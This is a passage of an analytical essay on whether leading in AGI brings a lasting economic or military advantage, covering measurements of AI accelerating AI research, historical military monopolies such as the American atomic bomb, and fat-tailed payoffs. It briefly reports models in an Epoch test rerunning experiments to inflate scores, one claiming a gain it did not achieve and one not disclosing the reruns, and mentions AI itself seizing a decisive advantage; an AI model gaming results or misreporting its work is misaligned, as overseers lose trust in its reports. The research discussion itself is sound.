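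RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits intelligence explosions best, where strong denial that begins early prevents about a quarter of 100-fold gaps. Against the slower routes, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a five-fold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

A follower can deny the leader chips only if it, or a country willing to help it, controls something in the supply chain that the leader can't replace. A state that had given up frontier AI might still have this power if it made essential chipmaking equipment. The model has only two blocs, so it can't represent an alliance with such a state. It also doesn't explicitly include trade between the blocs, and it assumes that AI can completely replace human workers. According to an appendix, relaxing this last assumption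 wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

RAND's results also concern relative income, not the share of the gains that the leader captures. The equations describe only the gap between the blocs' incomes. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could be much richer than it is today if AI had made both blocs grow, or poorer if the leader had cut it off from the technology. In the first case, the follower might object mainly to the power that the leader's wealth would bring. In the second, the follower would suffer a large loss even if it cared only about its own living standards.

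## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The models in which a leader's advantage grows assume that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Researchers have measured several parts of this feedback. Most of their work concerns how fast AI is improving, which doesn't show whether the leader or the whole field benefits.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson's condition for an intelligence explosion is that software efficiency doubles more than once each time research effort doubles. If both have grown steadily for years, dividing efficiency's growth rate by that of research effort gives the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort. For example, if the research workforce doubled every 14 months and efficiency every 10, that number would be 1.4.

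In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated returns of about 1.4 for image recognition but about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden started from the image recognition figure, adjusted it for how a software explosion would differ from past research, and arrived at a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would soon slow down at the bottom of that range and become extremely fast at the top. They thought it about 60% likely that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one.

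These estimates may all credit extra researchers with some progress that came from extra chips. Researchers test ideas by training models, so the computing power they used grew along with their numbers. This makes the estimates a weaker guide to a software explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below one, the supply of chips limits the pace of research, however many researchers are added. At 0.5, with both inputs equally important at the start, even an infinite number of researchers could only double that pace.

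Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which means that limited computing power would not put a ceiling on progress from adding researchers. Their alternative model assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. It gave roughly zero, which means that adding researchers without more computing power would achieve nothing. Data on four companies can't show which model is right.

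Davidson has argued against the second version, pointing out that algorithms kept improving even though the largest models grew so quickly that companies could run few experiments at full scale. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer. A developer that could not add chips would gain less from such discoveries.

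### The length of tasks AI can do

METR compares AI models with skilled people, most of whom have several years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It records how long people take to complete each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

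METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months and report that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

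The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of two or more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Models passed through the two-to-30-minute range before 2025, which would have made the older trend look faster than it was. If so, the true acceleration is larger than the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months suggests.

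But the tasks favour AI, because most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best on this kind of task. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's newest tests also include work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

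### Pretraining loss

Developers train a model to predict text before they teach it to reason or follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the newer model 47%.

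Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction normally takes much more computing power. Pachocki expects further large advances in capability when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. At the old rate, this would have taken more than three years.

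The sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, more than three years' worth at 0.022 a year, so the loss must have fallen little for much of the time that followed. Models still improved in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI may therefore have turned its attention back to pretraining in 2026, with or without AI's help, so the losses alone can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

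### Tests of AI as a researcher

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether a model can carry out a research project alone. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, worth thousands of dollars.

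Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. With training time held equal, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to raise their scores by luck, and Sol did not disclose this in its write-up. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still could not match the original result.

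This was a demanding comparison, because most human attempts at a new training method also fail, and Epoch chose one that had worked. It also covered only one task, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar result. AI agents did all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were not yet published, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI also struggles with ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

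AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone, and the size of the speedup depends on the work it leaves to people. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, unless researchers change their methods to use more programming and less of everything else.

Controlled experiments are the best way to measure such a speed-up, but the main ones cover software development in general rather than AI research specifically. In 2025 METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included zero. By then, many developers avoided submitting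 tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true benefit was probably larger.

The first experiment is a reason to distrust company surveys that ask staff how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's use of such a survey, partly because few people had answered it and partly because of how the questions were framed.

### METR's study of Anthropic

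The best evidence on a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous 19 months.

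| | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers together | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is some evidence against a tight computing bottleneck. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so the study doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

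Anthropic's own numbers were similar. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

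Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is disputed. A doubled pace shows that better AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but an intelligence explosion also requires returns to software research above one, and one change of pace over about a year can't establish that.

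### Whether the leader keeps the speed-up

Even a large acceleration may not help the leader, because its rivals may speed up just as much. The table illustrates this with a follower that starts four months behind. The last column gives the capability gap as the number of months it would have taken to close at the old pace of progress.

| | Follower's lag | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 4 months | 4 |
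| Both progress twice as fast, and the lag halves | 2 months | 4 |
| Both progress twice as fast, but the lag stays the same | 4 months | 8 |
| Only the leader progresses twice as fast, after one year | 8 months | 16 |

A growing lag in months between the first and second developers would be the clearest sign that only the leader is benefiting from its speed-up. A constant lag is more ambiguous, because the follower is improving as fast as the leader did a few months earlier, but the gap in capability can still widen if both accelerate.

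Public data show no developer pulling away while research was speeding up. Google led Epoch AI's capability index at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took the lead 16 days later. Google regained it in November 2025 and lost it after 23 days. By November 2026, the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with roughly equal scores.

Open models also lag by only four months on average. But if the field now moves 1.4 times as fast, four months of progress equals 5.6 months at the old pace, so the capability gap may have grown even if the lag has barely changed.

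If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace and its rivals at 1.4 times, as METR's figures suggest, it would gain six months' worth of old progress on them each year, or a little over four months at their new pace. But METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Fable 5.2 also roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least part of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up rather than pulling ahead.

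Much of the speed-up is available to anyone who pays for it, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that help with their own research. They can still keep private an unreleased model, a better method, or the computing power to run many more copies of a model. If computing power limited research, an intelligence explosion would be less likely, but a large supply of chips would be a more lasting research advantage.

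Developers try to protect their methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It presumably wouldn't have done so if its advantage came only from better models and more chips, which nobody can copy from a document. So at least part of Anthropic's speed-up seems to come from knowledge that other developers could use if it leaked.

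Unreleased models are the largest gap in the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models' results, and that the faster trend becomes clear only with Anthropic's internal models. A leading company could be extending its advantage internally while public scores remain close. Pachocki wants developers to compare their progress using pretraining loss, but OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, so they can't be compared with another company's losses on different text.

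To measure the true gap between two developers, someone would have to run the same private tests on both companies' best internal models at the same time, and repeat this every few months. METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this looks feasible if the companies agree.

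## Military monopolies and whether AGI could create a lasting one

A company that leads in AI can keep secrets, sue imitators and cut prices, but it can't order its competitors to stop. A state with a large enough military lead can do that, and can also demand territory or trade terms that nobody would sell. Force could therefore enlarge a leader's share of the gains and keep that share from shrinking.

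Britain used its lead in steam power against China in the war of 1839 to 1842. British steamships could fight far up Chinese rivers and tow sailing warships, and China had nothing comparable. The peace treaty gave Britain Hong Kong, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports. A further agreement held most Chinese import duties to about 5%, and China did not regain control of its tariffs until around 1930. Britain soon had to share the trading rights, because the United States and France obtained similar treaties.

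The Western powers used their military lead to extract concessions from Japan, but not to stop it from catching up. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and it was free of the resulting treaties by 1911. In the meantime, Britain sold it modern warships. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) reports that Japan's navy still used mostly British-made ships in 1905, but that by the 1920s its dockyards could match any in the world.

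### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, by the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* All eight earlier nuclear explosions were American, according to a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council.

Some of the best-informed Americans expected the monopoly to last much longer. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, both expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb. Their estimates were unusually long. Many of the project's scientists expected three to six years. The Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and repeated that forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after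 the Soviet test.

Groves had counted on a shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain tried to pre-empt a scarce input by buying up the world's best ore. But Soviet geologists found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, partly because the Soviet Union used poorer ore than Groves had thought worthwhile.

Espionage also helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The American government itself published a general history of the project in August 1945. The destruction of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon would work.

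The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and an entire industry to supply them. Stalin gave the project priority in money, scientists and prison labour. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved one or two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly to five or six years, but probably not to twenty.

The monopoly gave Stalin a strong reason to hurry. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues at Yale had foreseen this in a February 1946 draft, *Atomic Power and World Order*, because they thought no powerful country would voluntarily accept such inferiority. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue, in a book summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, that Stalin would have done anything to get a bomb because he was sure the Americans meant to use theirs against him.

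The United States had few atomic bombs while it was the only country that had any. The American figures below are declassified totals, and the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. The bomb probably helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. It also reassured Western Europeans, who faced a much larger Soviet army after most American troops had gone home.

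The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe, supporting the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, or blockading West Berlin the same year. Stalin did not attack the aircraft that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have restrained him, but fear of a conventional war may have done so too. The United States won no concessions from the Soviet Union like those Britain gained in its treaty with China.

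Truman could have tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by force. The historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning. But it conflicted with a strong American belief in never striking first, so leaders who favoured it tended to discuss it in cryptic terms.

There were practical obstacles too. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep its army out of Western Europe. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were. As long as officials believed they had several years left, they could put off the decision.

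The American nuclear monopoly shows that a monopoly on a technology can end before its holder has built enough of it to dominate anyone. By the time the United States had thousands of weapons, the Soviet Union could retaliate. But this is only one case, and a more ruthless government might have attacked, or at least threatened to.

The United States kept a much larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union for years after losing its monopoly. It also tried to renew its technical lead with the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. A determined rival caught up technically and did so quickly, even though nuclear weapons spread slowly overall and only nine countries have them today.

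### Money, organisation and the spread of weapons

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends mostly on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, describes several of his cases.

| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who adopted it |
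|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A great deal, though less over time | Little | Mainly major powers at first; many allies relied on American protection |
| Aircraft carriers | A great deal | A great deal | Very few navies; most bought submarines and missiles to counter carriers |
| Suicide bombing | Little | A great deal | Newer groups such as al-Qaeda, but not the IRA or ETA |

An innovation that requires a lot of reorganisation can hurt the country that leads. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Britain invented the aircraft carrier but at first used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that carriers could attack by themselves. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked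 out a better way to combine them.

A leader can also destroy the value of its own earlier investments. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose speed and long-range guns made every older battleship obsolete. Britain had more of those older ships than any other country, so it lost the most, and Germany gained a chance to narrow the gap.

Britain lost its technical lead in battleships within a few years but kept its lead in numbers throughout the First World War. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany matched the Dreadnought in three to five years, even though the head of its navy had obstructed research on the turbines that drove such ships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, about 2.5% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets, but Britain brought 28 modern battleships to Germany's 16 and continued its naval blockade.

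Horowitz expects technologies with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military ones, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy and sell them. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century. He therefore expects military AI based on commercial AI to spread fairly quickly, unless the computing power needed to develop it remains too expensive. Software for commanding a whole battle might have no commercial equivalent, so a lead in it could last longer.

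### Weapons that are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli think that modern weapons are much harder to imitate than the Dreadnought was. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. As the number of parts grows, they can interfere with one another in more ways. Engineers learn to solve these problems through experience, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint.

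The main example is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also bought foreign engines to study and spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with an older, underpowered engine and was easier to detect than the F-22.

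Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. The United States needed ten years to relearn how to make one material for its nuclear warheads, because the staff who knew how had left and the records were poor. Restarting production of the F-22 six years after it ended would have cost an estimated $10 billion.

The comparison with Germany is not entirely fair, because in 1906 Germany already produced more steel than Britain and was one of the most advanced industrial countries. China in the late 1990s had experience building only old Soviet designs, so it would have struggled to match the latest American aircraft even if they had been simpler. Horowitz also considers stealth an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. China has since fitted the J-20 with better engines of its own and built more J-20s than the United States built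 F-22s. Still, twelve years or more is a long time for a military advantage to last.

Building advanced chips, like building a stealth fighter, depends on unwritten knowledge, and so does fitting AI into ships, aircraft and command systems. But a trained model is a file. A thief who copies it needs only suitable computers to run it, and does not have to learn how its makers trained it.

### How electricity changed warfare

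Most research on military innovation concerns particular weapons. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) instead studied how electricity changed armed forces, because they expect AI to have a similarly broad effect.

Inventors and journalists predicted that electricity would produce rays that could kill whole armies, and in the 1930s the British government was still asking a scientist whether Germany might have such a weapon. Electricity turned out to matter more for searchlights, aiming guns and, above all, communication. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

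Military uses of electricity took decades to spread. The first practical industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but only about half of Britain's battle fleet had centrally directed gunfire by 1914, and radar did not play a major part in a war until the 1940s. The American navy took around fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because captains did not want orders from shore.

Electricity also let factories produce more. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was making 30,000 a year by the end of the war, though electric power was only one reason for the increase.

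Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours countries with many civilian engineers and companies that know how to use it. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but had few electrical firms of its own. In 1914 its army was so short of equipment and trained staff that it sent messages the Germans could read, which contributed to a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg. Russia's submarines were much closer to Britain's in quality, which Ding and Dafoe take as evidence that the problem was Russia's electrical industry and not just general backwardness.

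They therefore disagree that commercial technologies necessarily level the balance of power. A rival may buy the same equipment but lack the people to use it widely. Ding makes a parallel argument about economic power. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not arrive until the 2050s.

That date now looks too late to rely on. Technologies have spread faster with each generation, and AGI could do some of the engineering and training that slowed electrification. But AGI couldn't as easily get admirals to give up authority, and one historical case isn't enough to estimate how long that would take. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a leader's military advantage would grow gradually, giving rivals time to respond, but could then last a long time.

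### Why AGI might be different

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that whether one AI project finishes alone depends on how far the nearest follower trails the leader and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability. The lag between rivals was often short in Cold War races. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Even a four-month lag is enough for the leader to finish alone if AI makes the transition in weeks, but several rivals will probably go through it together if it takes decades.

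Bostrom considered why the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to take control of the world. People fear failure, have scruples and disagree among themselves, and he thought an AI with a similar advantage might have none of these constraints. A decisive strategic advantage could therefore belong to the AI itself rather than to the country that built it.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that the transition need not be sudden. The leader's advantage depends on how much progress fits into its lead. If a 25-year lead in military technology is decisive at the usual pace, two and a half years would be enough at ten times the pace, and three months at a hundred times. A leader could also lengthen its lead if it stopped selling or publishing its work. Davidson's objection, that followers with good AI could also copy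 faster, applies here too.

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. He notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost the ground war in 100 hours. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive.

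The comparison leaves out that the coalition's soldiers were better trained, that Iraqi commanders made serious mistakes, and that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also had its better weapons in the field, whereas a country with a lead in research might have only designs.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too. He suggests it could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, improve missile defence, or disable an enemy's forces by hacking and sabotage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that a leader might outmanoeuvre other governments without fighting, or stop them from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative but thinks it plausible after a large enough intelligence explosion.

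Forethought points out that a company would find it harder than a country to gain this kind of advantage. The company's own government starts with far more military power, can monitor it, and can take it over. The military advantage of leading in AI therefore goes mainly to states, even if a private company builds the AI.

### Surviving missiles and slow factories

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a secure second-strike capability, and it makes a state very hard to dominate.

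Suppose the rival has 500 warheads and the leader can stop each one with 99% reliability. On average, five would get through, and the chance of stopping all 500 is less than 1%. Even at 99.9% reliability, the chance of stopping them all is about 61%. The leader couldn't test the whole attack beforehand, so it would have to trust its AI's prediction.

These figures are based on the assumption that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If an attack disabled the rival's entire command system, none of the warheads might launch, which is why cyber operations are central to the argument for a decisive advantage. The rival can prepare for such an attack by building more weapons, storing them in different places or giving local commanders authority to fire. Some of these responses would make accidental war more likely.

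Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks existing kinds of AI could strain deterrence by making submarines and mobile missiles easier to track. He expects the danger to depend on how confident states are that their weapons would survive an attack, since a confident state has less reason to automate its nuclear forces or strike first in a crisis. He sets AGI aside, so his analysis doesn't settle whether a much more capable AI could defeat deterrence altogether.

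Manufacturing would also take time. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had 13 atomic bombs. AI might design a better interceptor in a day, but someone would still have to test it, build factories and produce thousands. A leader that began with 1% of the equipment it needed would take almost seven years to produce the rest if its stock doubled every year, and just under seven months if it doubled every month.

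Cyber operations need no factories, so they avoid most of this delay and are the most plausible way to turn a short lead in AI into a military one. But for the same reason, they are easier for a rival to copy, and defenders can often fix the weakness an attack exploits once they know about it.

AGI may not produce a military monopoly at all. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If the second effect is larger, the leader would gain less control and face more enemies able to do serious harm.

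### Rivals who act before the lead is complete

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to act while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this could prevent anyone from gaining a monopoly. If one state bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction and thought it already described the situation between the great powers. They recommended building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses.

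Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that month. They doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate and neither gains by attacking first. A state that relies on sabotage has to attack before the other side finishes, possibly with poor information about how close that side is. The researchers also questioned whether sabotage would reliably stop a project and whether the conflict would stay limited. A leading state that feared an attack could hide its work or spread it across many sites.

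History offers little guidance, because no state has bombed another nuclear power's laboratories to stop it from gaining a technological lead. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. The threat of being bombed may still deter a leading state, since an attack need only be likely enough to make pursuing the lead look too dangerous.

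The main difficulty is knowing when to act. In RAND's economic model, responses to an intelligence explosion mostly fail if they begin late, and the CIA's September 1949 forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival's progress. But a state that acts too early may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

Forethought suggests that rivals could also bargain for access to the leader's AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure. To make drastic action less likely, Forethought proposes that the leading project share major benefits with other countries and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. A state that gives up frontier AI may therefore still be able to protect itself, but its safety would depend on keeping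 a nuclear deterrent, a scarce input or powerful allies.

### Codebreaking and secret advantages

AI might also give a state an advantage that depends on secrecy, such as a way to break other countries' encryption. Britain had such an advantage during the First World War, when it broke German codes and read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war. But this kind of advantage lasts only while the other side keeps using the broken system.

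If an AI found a weakness in widely used encryption, a rival that learned the weakness existed could start moving to a different system without knowing the details. Its researchers would also know there was something to find, much as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. A competing developer with a similar model might make the same discovery without any hint.

An agency that found a weakness in an encryption method and kept it secret could exploit it for much longer than if the weakness were public. Replacing encryption across a whole country also takes years, so even a known weakness can remain useful against whoever is slowest to change.

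## Whether the payoffs to leading in AGI are fat-tailed

Even if leading in AI would probably bring only a modest rent, a small chance of dominating the world could account for most of the expected value of leading. People who call the payoff to AGI fat-tailed often mean something like this. Statisticians also use the term in a stricter sense, for a payoff whose average is infinite. If the payoff to AGI were like that, it would be hard to name a sum that could compensate a state for not competing.

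### How an average can be infinite

A payoff X has a power-law tail if the chance that it exceeds a large amount x is roughly

**P(X > x) = C / x^α**

where C is a constant. The tail index α measures how quickly large payoffs become rare. If α is 2, a payoff ten times as large is 100 times as rare. If α is 1 it is ten times as rare, and if α is 0.7 only about five times.

The average payoff depends on whether payoffs grow faster than their probability falls. The table shows how much each range of payoffs adds to the average for a power law whose smallest payoff is 1.

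| Range of payoffs | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0018 | 2.3 | 18 |
| Average over all payoffs | 2 | infinite | infinite |

If the tail index α is 1, each tenfold range of payoffs adds the same amount to the average, and if α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. The average is therefore infinite in both cases. If α is slightly above 1, the average is finite but still comes mostly from rare outcomes. At 1.1, the top 1% of outcomes account for about two-thirds of it.

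*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) defends models with an infinite average. Nobody can receive an infinite payoff, because the world contains a finite amount of money, but these models fit some data, including losses from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, better than the alternatives do. In such data, the sample average may never stabilize, however many cases researchers collect. An analyst can make the average finite by capping the payoff, but the average then depends on the cap. With a tail index of 0.7, raising a high cap tenfold roughly doubles the average.

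### What past inventions earned

Returns to invention are very unequal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions by companies and universities, and found that the top tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives the details and estimates the tail index for roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

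| Data | Cases | Earned by the top tenth | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions with German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions with German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six American universities | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups with venture capital, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
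| Start-ups with venture capital, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an index above one. Taken literally, the other estimates mean that the average return to an invention is infinite.

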